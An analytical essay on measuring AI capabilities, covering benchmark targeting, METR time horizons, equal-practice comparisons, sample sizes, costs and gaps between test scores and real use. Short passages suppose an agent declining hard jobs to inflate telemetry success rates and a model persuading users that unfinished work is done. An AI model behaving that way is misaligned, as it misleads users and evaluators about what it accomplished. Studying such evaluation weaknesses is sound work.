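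The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, got full credit on 24.0% of the public tasks. On the hardest tier, agents averaged less than 1%. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, but only 23.3% on ALE-CLI, the 105 tasks in the new benchmark that an agent can attempt from the command line.

Sun and colleagues name leaked tasks and training for the test as threats to their benchmark. They published only 150 tasks, kept 1,017 private, and had not finished reviewing the rest. They plan to move private tasks into the public set from time to time and retire old ones. But they also want developers to aim at the benchmark. They argue that progress speeds up once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers, and they recommend the easiest tier for "short-term leaderboard competition and rapid iteration." If agents eventually pass every task, Sun and colleagues would take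 that as a sign that AI can do the underlying jobs.

By October, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had built a training program around this kind of work. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes how the lab made training environments for a fairly small model with 35 billion parameters. The lab started with a few dozen good tasks prepared by hand. AI agents then used public code and datasets to produce variations on each task, changing at least two substantial features. For instance, if the original task was to reconcile a company's accounts in a spreadsheet, a variation might use another company's filings and ask for a database.

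Three agents handled each variation. One built the task along with a hidden reference answer and a grading program. Another audited the package without seeing the builder's reasoning, and a third compared the variation with the task it came from and rejected it if it had serious defects. The builder had to do the task to produce the reference answer, which also proved that the task was solvable. The grading program had to accept the right output and reject altered versions. Tasks that survived became seeds for the next round, and the collection grew to more than a thousand environments.

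Stronger models then attempted the tasks inside Claude Code. The lab kept the highest-scoring attempt at each task, plus a small share of serious failures, and trained its model to imitate them. The records of these attempts came to several hundred million tokens (words or parts of words).

The new model's score on ALE-CLI nearly doubled compared with its predecessor, Agents-A1. That is about nine more tasks out of 105. The lab reports 22 benchmarks in all. Scores rose on 18, stayed level on one and fell on three. The table shows some of them:

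| Benchmark | Kind of work | Agents-A1 | Sage-A1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-CLI | Professional projects | 10.2 | 19.1 |
| PinchBench | Assistant work, such as files and spreadsheets | 76.9 | 90.0 |
| VitaBench | Requests that a user may explain bit by bit | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing software | 43.6 | 61.2 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| GAIA | General assistant questions | 96.0 | 95.1 |
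| MatTools | Code that calculates properties of materials | 47.1 | 42.6 |

The gains on PinchBench and VitaBench could have carried over from the thousand environments, since both tests involve ordinary assistant work. But the lab also trained the model on software repair, machine learning, web research, science and long documents, any of which could have raised its scores on these tests and on ALE-CLI. To separate the effects, the lab would have to train a second model on everything except the thousand environments, and its results include no such model. The lab also ran ALE-CLI inside Claude Code, the program it had used to collect the training examples, so part of the gain on that test may come from the model's familiarity with the program.

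Training a model on programming does not necessarily improve its score on every programming test. The lab trained its model heavily on programming, and its score for repairing software rose by almost 18 points. Its score on SciCode, which also tests programming, did not change, although there was room to improve, since larger models score between 56 and 59. On MatTools, where the model also writes code, its score fell.

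The lab trained specialist models for science and web research, but it reports each one's scores only on tests in its own field. A version trained only on science improved from 2.5% to 70.0% on a set of research problems. After the lab combined its specialists into one model, that model scored 48.3% on the same problems. The lab acknowledges that the combined model does not keep the best performance of every specialist. Gains in different fields can therefore interfere with each other as well as carry over.

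At a minimum, Sage-A1.5 makes it plausible that a developer can use knowledge of what kind of work a test contains to raise a model's score a lot within months. Scores on the private tasks could narrow down the explanation. Sun and colleagues found the public tasks representative of the full set, so if the new model's lead over its predecessor were much smaller on the private tasks, something about the public tasks probably influenced its training. An equal lead would rule that out, but would not show whether the model had improved at work unlike anything in the benchmark.

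The leading models have improved too. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, with 45.9%. That is nearly twice the best score in June, but the versions may not be comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6% on version 1.1, while another Snorkel AI page lists it at 34.2% on what seems to be an earlier version.

### Fourteen tasks on METR's plot

METR's plot of time horizons is one of the best-known measurements of AI progress. In December 2025, the forum post *How to game the METR plot* argued that developers could raise their results by training on hacking contests and machine learning problems. The leading models' horizons that year were mostly between one and four hours, but METR had only 14 tasks that take a person that long. METR publishes a description of each task, and most of those 14 were of these two kinds, which a developer could easily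 buy more of to train on.

A rough calculation shows how much a few tasks matter. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. One commenter pointed out that if the tasks' lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the result is close to what one gets by looking up the model's overall success rate in the list of lengths. Going from one hour to four means doubling the length twice, so 14 tasks make seven per doubling. Each additional task solved then multiplies the horizon by

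2^(1/7) ≈ 1.10.

Learning to solve five more hacking contests would raise a model's horizon from 2 hours to about 3.3 hours, even if the model got no better at anything else.

The post's example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that avoiding a field in training can have the opposite effect. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at only 59 minutes. It had failed all the tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the estimate. There were only six of these, mostly hacking contests, and the post's author suspects that Anthropic had been wary of training a model to hack. If so, that caution made the model look weaker in general.

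The author concedes that developers probably want these skills anyway. OpenAI had openly made hacking and machine learning priorities for its Codex models. A gain from training on machine learning is real progress toward AI that can do machine learning research, so the plot is still informative about how soon that could happen. But people also use the plot to forecast AI's effect on law or management. The author doubts that the results extend that far because the plot "measures exactly what the labs are focusing on."

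Several METR employees replied. One, speaking personally, had tried a different curve and still found exponential growth, so the trend does not depend on the choice of curve. Someone who helped write METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons to be careful with time horizons. Another commenter defended the trend because it covered six years and had turned up in other data. This is a good defense of the older results, since nobody could target METR's plot before it appeared in March 2025, but a weaker one for later results.

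The leading models are now far past four hours, so those 14 tasks no longer determine their results. The same weakness will return whenever the longest tasks are few and of a known kind. METR later found that models lag on designing evaluations and judging arguments, which is also what one would expect if they had improved most in the areas where developers trained them.

### Giving every model the same practice

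Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder method for protecting hidden test sets, has also sought a way to compare models whose developers have prepared them differently. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He and his colleagues use the term *training on the test task* for any use of knowledge about a test during training. Some forms are hard to notice, such as rewriting ordinary training text as questions and answers, or trying several mixtures of data and keeping the one that scores best. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to rank documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keep roughly the top tenth. A developer can target a test this way even if none of the documents contains a test question.

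Hardt's group accepts that developers will do this, so its remedy is to give every model the same additional practice before comparing them. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose practice can add up to 16 points to a model's score, and each 1,000 practice tasks add half of whatever is still missing. Without practice, model A would score 50 and model B would score 56. But A's developer has already trained it on 2,000 such tasks, which added 12 points, while B has had no practice. An evaluator then trains both on the same new tasks:

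| | Score as released | After 1,000 shared tasks | After 3,000 shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 64 | 65.5 |
| Model B | 56 | 64 | 70 |

A starts out 6 points ahead and ends up 4.5 points behind, because it had already gained most of what it could from practice. With more practice, B's lead would approach 6 points, the difference before either model had practiced. With fewer than 1,000 practice tasks, A would still be ahead, so the evaluator has to provide enough practice.

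Real rankings change in the same way. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 tests, training each model separately for each test. In one question-answering ranking, Qwen2-7B rose from 40th as released to 10th after equal training, while Pythia-12B fell from 23rd to 33rd.

Leaving ties aside, two tests also agreed more often on which of two models was better, about 76% of the time when the group tested the models as released and about 88% after equal practice (average Kendall rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76). Much of the disagreement between the tests thus seems to have come from differences in preparation. Among models without instruction training, those that were better at predicting text before the extra practice also tended to do better on the tests after it, which suggests that the practice revealed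 an existing difference rather than just making the models more alike.

This remedy would be hard to apply to consequential tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose tests with at least 1,000 training examples, most of them multiple choice, and models with at most 14 billion parameters. Few kinds of professional work have that many examples, and outsiders can't freely retrain most leading models. Wang and Heckel used a form of reinforcement learning that requires no separate training set. It made the rankings on two math tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agree about as closely as ordinary practice did, but the evaluator must still be able to train the model.

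Testing models after equal practice also measures something different from an ordinary test. A law firm that wants to use a model immediately should choose A, which is currently better at the tested work, but a company that plans to train the model on its own data should probably choose B. Neither ranking shows whether A's practice made it better at anything else.

### An announced test beside an unannounced one

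An experiment would be the most direct way to find out. Suppose an evaluator writes two equally difficult sets of legal tasks, one about contracts and the other about property disputes. It chooses one at random to announce, in this case the contracts test, and keeps the other secret. Models at first score 30% on both. A year later, new models score 70% on contracts and 50% on property disputes. The 20-point gap is a good estimate of how much of the gain on contracts did not carry over to property disputes. The 20 points gained on both tests include whatever did carry over, along with progress that would have happened anyway. Separating those two would require a comparison with developers who had ignored the announcement.

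The meaning of the gap depends on how similar the two sets are. If both were about contracts, practice for one would also help with the other, and the gap would show little except whether items had leaked. If one were about contracts and the other about chemistry, the gap might exist only because AI was improving faster in one field.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues came close to this design by changing the form of a test but not its questions. They used ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In the usual version of both, the model doesn't see a list of answers. Researchers instead calculate which answer has the highest probability, according to the model, of following the question. Newer models did no better in this format than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers listed four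 possible answers with each question, as in MMLU, the newer models did clearly better.

The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice. If their lead had come from greater scientific knowledge or from memorizing the questions, they should have led in both versions. Skill at multiple choice carries over to any other multiple-choice test, so scores on several benchmarks could have risen together without any gain in knowledge.

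The experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues and by Mercor also suggest that gains carry over best to similar tasks. Epoch AI's puzzles from an unnamed game are the best evidence for wider improvement, but without a comparable game that was announced, we can't tell how much larger the gain would have been if developers had known what to train for.

Comparing scores on two tests can mislead when the tests differ in difficulty. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports that the best agent scored 24.0% when Mercor published that benchmark in January. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on an updated version. Sonnet 5.5 is also the best model on *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's test of tax work, but it passes only 10.8% of attempts. The gap could mean that developers trained for the better-known test and the gain didn't carry over, or the tax test might be harder. Surge AI passes an attempt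 only if it scores at least 95% on the rubric, and its tasks require agents to notice problems that the client may have missed. To measure the effect of targeting, the two companies would need tests of similar difficulty with the same passing standard, and they would have had to keep one of them secret since January.

These results are scattered, so my reading of them is rough. The safest assumption for now is that gains from training extend to unseen tasks of the same kind and shrink as tasks become less similar. Most of the controlled studies used small or old models. A developer that trains on a much wider range of work may get broader gains, as the founders of Mechanize expect.

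### What a developer can do with each design

A developer can still train for a secret task set the way the Shanghai lab did, using only a few dozen seed tasks and a description of the work. Replacing old tasks with new ones of the same kind gives little protection. Variety helps more, because a developer that wants to raise its score across 55 fields has to train for all of them, and a model that has practiced such different jobs is more likely to be useful in others. An evaluator can also conceal the kind of task, as Epoch AI does with its game, but then outsiders can't judge whether the work matters.

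When experts do the grading, a developer can train a model on rubrics from its own experts and learn what graders like to see. The evaluator can respond by changing the graders and asking them to look for different faults, but this makes this year's scores harder to compare with last year's.

An uplift trial in which people work on their own projects gives AI developers no fixed task to copy. But developers who know the design are aware that researchers will measure working time, and a model can shorten that time by persuading people that unfinished work is done. METR's first trial partly guarded against this by counting the time participants spent on changes that reviewers asked for. So far, though, such trials have had more trouble with people refusing to work without AI than with AI developers targeting the measurement.

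Deployment telemetry is the easiest of the four for a developer to influence, since the company that trains the model usually designs the measurement too. A company can raise the recorded success rate without helping its users, for example by making its agent decline difficult work. Suppose users bring an agent 50 easy jobs, of which it completes 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it completes 20%, for a total of 55 out of 100. A new version is no more capable but talks users out of 30 of the hard jobs. It completes 49 of the remaining 70, so its success rate rises from 55% to 70% even though it completes six fewer jobs.

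## How much small samples can show, and what they cost

Even when no developer has trained for a test, luck affects the scores. A test made of 20 client projects is a sample of all the projects an evaluator could have picked, and another 20 would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how much such results typically vary. If a model can do a share *p* of all projects of this kind and the evaluator picks *n* of them at random, the standard error of the model's score is

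√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error of a 50% pass rate on 20 tasks is about 11 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin of error is about 22 points either way. A model that passes 10 of the 20 tasks might be able to do 28% of such work or 72% of it. With 240 tasks, the margin is about 6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

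Twenty tasks are still enough for some purposes. If a model fails all of them, it can probably do less than 14% of similar tasks, since a model that could do 14% would fail all twenty only about 5% of the time. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call accepted benchmarks with ten or twenty tasks. A set that small can show that models have gone from failing nearly every task to passing most, but it can't rank two good models.

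### Comparing two models

Suppose model A can do 50% of some kind of work and model B can do 40%, and an evaluator gives each of them *n* different tasks. The standard error of the gap between their scores is √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / *n*), or √(0.49 / *n*). By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, luck would push the measured gap below the threshold half the time. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The evaluator therefore needs

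*n* = 2.8² × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 385 tasks per model.

With 20 tasks per model, the power is only about 10%, and the measured gap would have to exceed 30 points to be significant. An evaluator who detected the difference would therefore report a gap at least three times the true one.

The evaluator can save a lot of work by giving both models the same tasks. If the set happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, and much of that effect cancels when the scores are compared. Suppose both models pass 35% of the tasks and both fail 45%, while A alone passes 15% and B alone passes 5%. The 0.49 in the formula then becomes 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, and about 150 shared tasks are enough. The saving depends on the same tasks being hard for both models, and if their successes were unrelated, sharing tasks would save almost nothing.

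Running each task several times helps less than one might expect. Ten runs on each of 20 tasks give 200 results, but a model that passes a task once will usually pass it again. If the correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.5, the 200 results are worth only

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36

independent ones. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 40. Repeated runs make it clearer how well the model does on those 20 tasks, but add little about how it would do on others.

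The correlation can be higher than that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, the correlation was about 0.67, and METR's six runs of each task gave about as much information as single runs of 1.4 separate tasks.

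Trials need large numbers for the same reason. If AI raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task from 5% to 10%, a trial needs

2.8² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430 people

in each arm to have 80% power. Active Site had 77 and 76, which would have been enough for the much higher success rates it planned for. At the rates it actually saw, a trial of that size would detect a doubling only about one time in five.

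METR's first developer trial had 246 tasks but only 16 developers, and tasks done by the same person are not fully independent. METR allowed for this when it calculated an interval from a 1.6% to a 39.0% slowdown. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recalculated the interval with a method suited to small groups and got a range from a 0.2% speed-up to a 41.6% slowdown. The estimate is unchanged and the intervals are nearly the same, but only METR's excludes zero, so a reader who cares only about statistical significance would draw opposite conclusions from them.

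### How METR estimates a time horizon

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits this curve to its results:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *P* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and a higher *β* means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. With *α* = 3 and *β* = 0.5, that is 64 minutes. The same model would complete 27% of tasks four times as long, and its 80% horizon would be about 9 minutes.

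Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at long tasks it used to fail. The improvement flattens the fitted curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks.

METR also has to know how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours count as four hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

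Long tasks are the scarcest and the least well timed. METR's original suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 took a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and the long ones to 31, but people had been timed on only 5 of those. The larger suite narrowed the intervals for strong models. It also changed the estimates for models that had not themselves changed, as these horizons in minutes show:

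| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

METR attributes these changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, making AI progress look faster.

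### From 5 hours to 66

Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the number literally. The upper bound is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the suite had few of those left.

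In an interview quoted in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Statistical choices also matter. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which probably explains why Becker mentioned 14.5 hours and Cotra 12.

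The interval for Opus 4.6 overlaps with those for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The models could still be distinguishable, because they attempted mostly the same tasks, so the luck of which tasks were selected partly cancels when they are compared. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could say by how much. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

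Its November update raised this ceiling. Kinniment and colleagues used a suite that, according to Newsroom America, includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week and the latest doubling time of roughly 3.6 months come from this update. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold under METR's original estimate of seven months.

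These figures depend heavily on how well METR can estimate the length of tasks that nobody has been timed on. If its experts estimated one-hour tasks correctly but guessed 40 hours for tasks that would take 20, a model with a measured horizon of 40 hours would have a true horizon of 20, and growth between the two lengths would look faster than it was. If the experts instead overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, all horizons would be twice their true length, but the doubling time would be right.

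### What statisticians found in the data

Several outsiders have reanalyzed METR's data and generally find the trend more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. This widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

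ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. METR would then underestimate recent models' horizons relative to those of older models, and true progress would be faster than its estimate.

METR's formula uses a straight line, which assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned this assumption. They replaced the line with a flexible curve and fitted it to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved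 much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both changes are tenfold.

To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. Their estimates did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

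They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a good measure of AI ability even where the hours and minutes on it are misleading.

This matters for the November results because the data behind the reanalysis stopped at tasks of about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether the line stays straight for longer tasks. If there were another flat stretch between a day and a week, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from one day to one week. A steep stretch would make rapid progress look like a slowdown.

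Moss (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He thinks the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. A model that passes 80% of tasks of typical difficulty might pass 97% of easier ones but only 35% of harder ones, and the average of those two rates is 66%. Nguyen and Fithian's main statistical model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Its curves for the strongest AI models nearly match those from simpler statistical models, so a tenfold error seems unlikely for those AI models. Moss also argues that the data can't distinguish between different shapes of growth, which is a bigger problem for anyone who extends the trend several years ahead.

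### The price of each design

Better estimates need more tasks or people, and both are expensive for consequential work. Lu and colleagues estimate that the 94 tasks in AlphaEval, their benchmark of work from seven companies, represent 2,420 hours of professional labor worth $154,000 to $231,000. That is about 26 hours and $1,640 to $2,460 per task, or $64 to $95 an hour. The table applies these rates to other tests where possible. The two hours per programming task, the $100 per laboratory session and the hour per expert check are assumptions, and the totals leave out the costs of staff, equipment and computing.

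| What the evaluator pays for | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work behind 385 tasks like AlphaEval's | 385 × $1,640 to $2,460 | $0.6 to $0.9 million |
| The same for 150 tasks shared by both models | 150 × $1,640 to $2,460 | $0.25 to $0.37 million |
| Expert grading of one model on GDPval's 220 public tasks | 1,980 comparisons × 1 hour × $64 to $95 | $127,000 to $188,000 |
| Developers' pay in a trial like METR's first | 246 tasks × 2 hours × $150 | $74,000 |
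| Participants' pay in a biology trial with 430 people per arm | 860 people × 39 sessions × $100 | $3.4 million |
| Expert checks of 400 real sessions with an agent | 400 × 1 hour × $64 to $95 | $26,000 to $38,000 |

An evaluator pays for the professional work once and can then test many models on the same tasks until they are no longer useful. But the evaluator must pay the same amount for expert grading of each new model, so grading eight models a year on GDPval's tasks would cost more than $1 million. This cost is a strong reason to use automated graders, even though they make mistakes.

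METR's first trial looks cheap compared with the biology trial, partly because each developer worked both with and without AI. But its confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. Halving that width would take roughly four times as much work, with about 64 developers and around $300,000 in pay.

Records of real use are easy to collect because the company already has the sessions, but a larger sample doesn't correct a judge's errors. For the agent that completes 30% of its tasks while an automatic judge reports 40%, a million sessions would give a very precise estimate of the wrong number. If experts check 400 randomly chosen sessions, the company can measure how often the judge is wrong and subtract the error. The corrected success rate would have a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with about 4.5 points using only the experts' verdicts on those 400 sessions, so the automatic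 judge is still useful.

Timing people on long tasks is a separate expense. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR's usual four attempts would cost $32,000. He doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers at any price, because many would have to quit their jobs to take part.

### Are benchmarks doomed?

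When Epoch AI debated this question on its podcast, the host gave the pessimists' case that evaluators now spend millions of dollars on benchmarks that models often master within months. A benchmark might take six months to build, and by then models may already be able to do most of it.

Epoch AI's Greg Burnham thinks this is too gloomy. He calls the present "a golden age of benchmarking" because models can do more, so there is more to find out about them. He suggests measuring the cost of benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. He also thinks a benchmark is useful even if models pass all of it on the day it is released, because people then know that AI can do those tasks. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years because its makers paid several experts to check each question.

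Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks will keep getting more expensive, but he expects their value to rise too, because knowing what an AI system can do matters more when the system is powerful. If every existing benchmark were too easy, people would pay a great deal for one that wasn't. AI also helps build the tests. When pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that it doubles his speed, though he knows METR found that people are bad at estimating this.

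Adamczewski's own project, MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is designed so that its tasks can easily be made harder. A model gets a program's documentation and a working copy of the program, but not its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Tasks can range from utilities of a few dozen lines to the largest software in the world. Even so, models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. One system rebuilt a document converter whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses, very roughly, that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do this without AI.

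Cost alone seems unlikely to prevent tests of consequential work, at least if AI companies or governments are willing to pay for them. Time is a harder limit, because timing people on a 160-hour task takes four weeks of each person's work. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, the equivalent task a year later will take 1,600 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, during which horizons would double nearly three times. Evaluators will therefore have to rely on estimates of human time or use a different measure, such as program size, which MirrorCode can use.

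MirrorCode is easy to expand because the original program specifies exactly what the new one has to do. Most long projects have no such specification, so Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities evaluators can measure and the ones people care about. Burnham's optimism is more convincing for programming than for management, where a larger budget would buy more tasks but not necessarily a reliable way to score them.

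### Getting more from fewer tasks

Burnham recommends releasing a few hard tasks early and building the full set only if models fail them. This saves an evaluator from spending half a year on a test that is already too easy. Evaluators can also get more information from the tasks they have.

Partial credit can reduce the number of tasks needed. With pass/fail scoring and a 50% pass rate, each task's score has a variance of 0.25. If graders give points for partly finished work and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is only a third as large. Detecting a 10-point gap between two models then takes about 130 tasks per model instead of 385, even without pairing. But a model could then raise its average by getting further on many jobs without finishing any more of them, and a client may have no use for a tax return that is 70% correct.

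Evaluators can also choose tasks to suit the model. In METR's formula, the information from one result is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of success, so it is largest when that chance is even. One such task gives about as much information as five that the model passes 95% of the time. Most of METR's 228 tasks were far too easy to help measure Opus 4.6. An adaptive test gives a harder task after each success and an easier one after each failure, so it soon reaches the informative tasks. It also exposes fewer secret tasks. However, the evaluator must already know how hard each task is for AI, usually from earlier models' results, and a model with unusual strengths and weaknesses may find different tasks hard. Adaptive tests also lose some of the benefit of pairing, since two models may attempt different tasks.

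Finally, evaluators can pool their results. Two organizations with 120 comparable tasks each would have margins of error of about 9 points separately and 6 together. They would only have to share how each model did, not the secret tasks themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks in a similar way. Nguyen and Fithian note that combining them produces an index that is harder to interpret than a number of hours.

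Pooling results would help most with trials, because few organizations can afford 860 participants. Six trials the size of Active Site's would together have enough people to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. If one team ran them every six months, the pace Luca Righetti recommends, the last would start two and a half years after the first, and the combined result would average over several generations of models. Six laboratories could instead run the trial at the same time, but they would need more of the experienced staff that Righetti considers the main shortage.

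## Why the designs disagree about the same models

In early 2025, the best AI models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, yet experienced developers in METR's trial took 19% longer when they could use such models. Larger samples would not have settled this disagreement, one of the sharpest between designs, because even the favorable end of the trial's confidence interval was a slight slowdown.

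Both results could be right. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and trying an agent first takes her 30 minutes of explaining, waiting and checking. If the agent succeeds half the time, she spends 30 minutes on half her tasks and 90 on the rest. That averages 60, so AI saves her no time. If half of the agent's successes also need 40 minutes of repairs before the project's maintainers will accept them, the average rises to 70 minutes and AI makes her 17% slower, even though the agent's benchmark score is 50% in both cases.

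### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR has twice checked how often code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. SWE-bench runs a project's tests on the agent's patch, a proposed set of changes to the code. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, also care whether others can read the new code and whether it follows the project's conventions.

In the first check, in August 2025, METR staff reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 fairly large tasks. The model passed the tests in about 38% of its attempts, but the reviewers considered none of its patches ready to merge.

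For the second check, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore have an adjusted rate of 50%.

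After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had only stylistic faults, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. The tests rarely failed a valid patch. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue.

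The agents had one attempt, whereas people usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

Leaked answers can't easily explain this gap, because a model that had memorized the real fix would satisfy the maintainers about as often as the original author did. Training models to pass tests could explain some of it, since tests don't reward readable code. If so, the gap should widen as developers do more of this training. Test scores did rise faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of widening.

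Cognition, which makes coding agents, has since built a benchmark around maintainers' standards. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on the benchmark's hardest tasks, 13.4%. The same model scored 87% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's tests. FrontierCode's graders are stricter, but its tasks are probably harder too.

### Turning an index into hours

By late 2026, people were arguing about a much larger disagreement between benchmarks and records of real use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the time horizons that benchmark scores imply with those he inferred from AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

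His starting point is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. On an invented benchmark with *D* = 2.5 and *α* = 4, GPT-5 (*C* = 2.65) would score about 65% and GPT-4o (*C* = 1.77) about 5%. A computer finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

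To convert capability into time, Ho and colleagues used models whose horizons METR had measured and fitted a line to the logarithm of those horizons. The result, in minutes, is

time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

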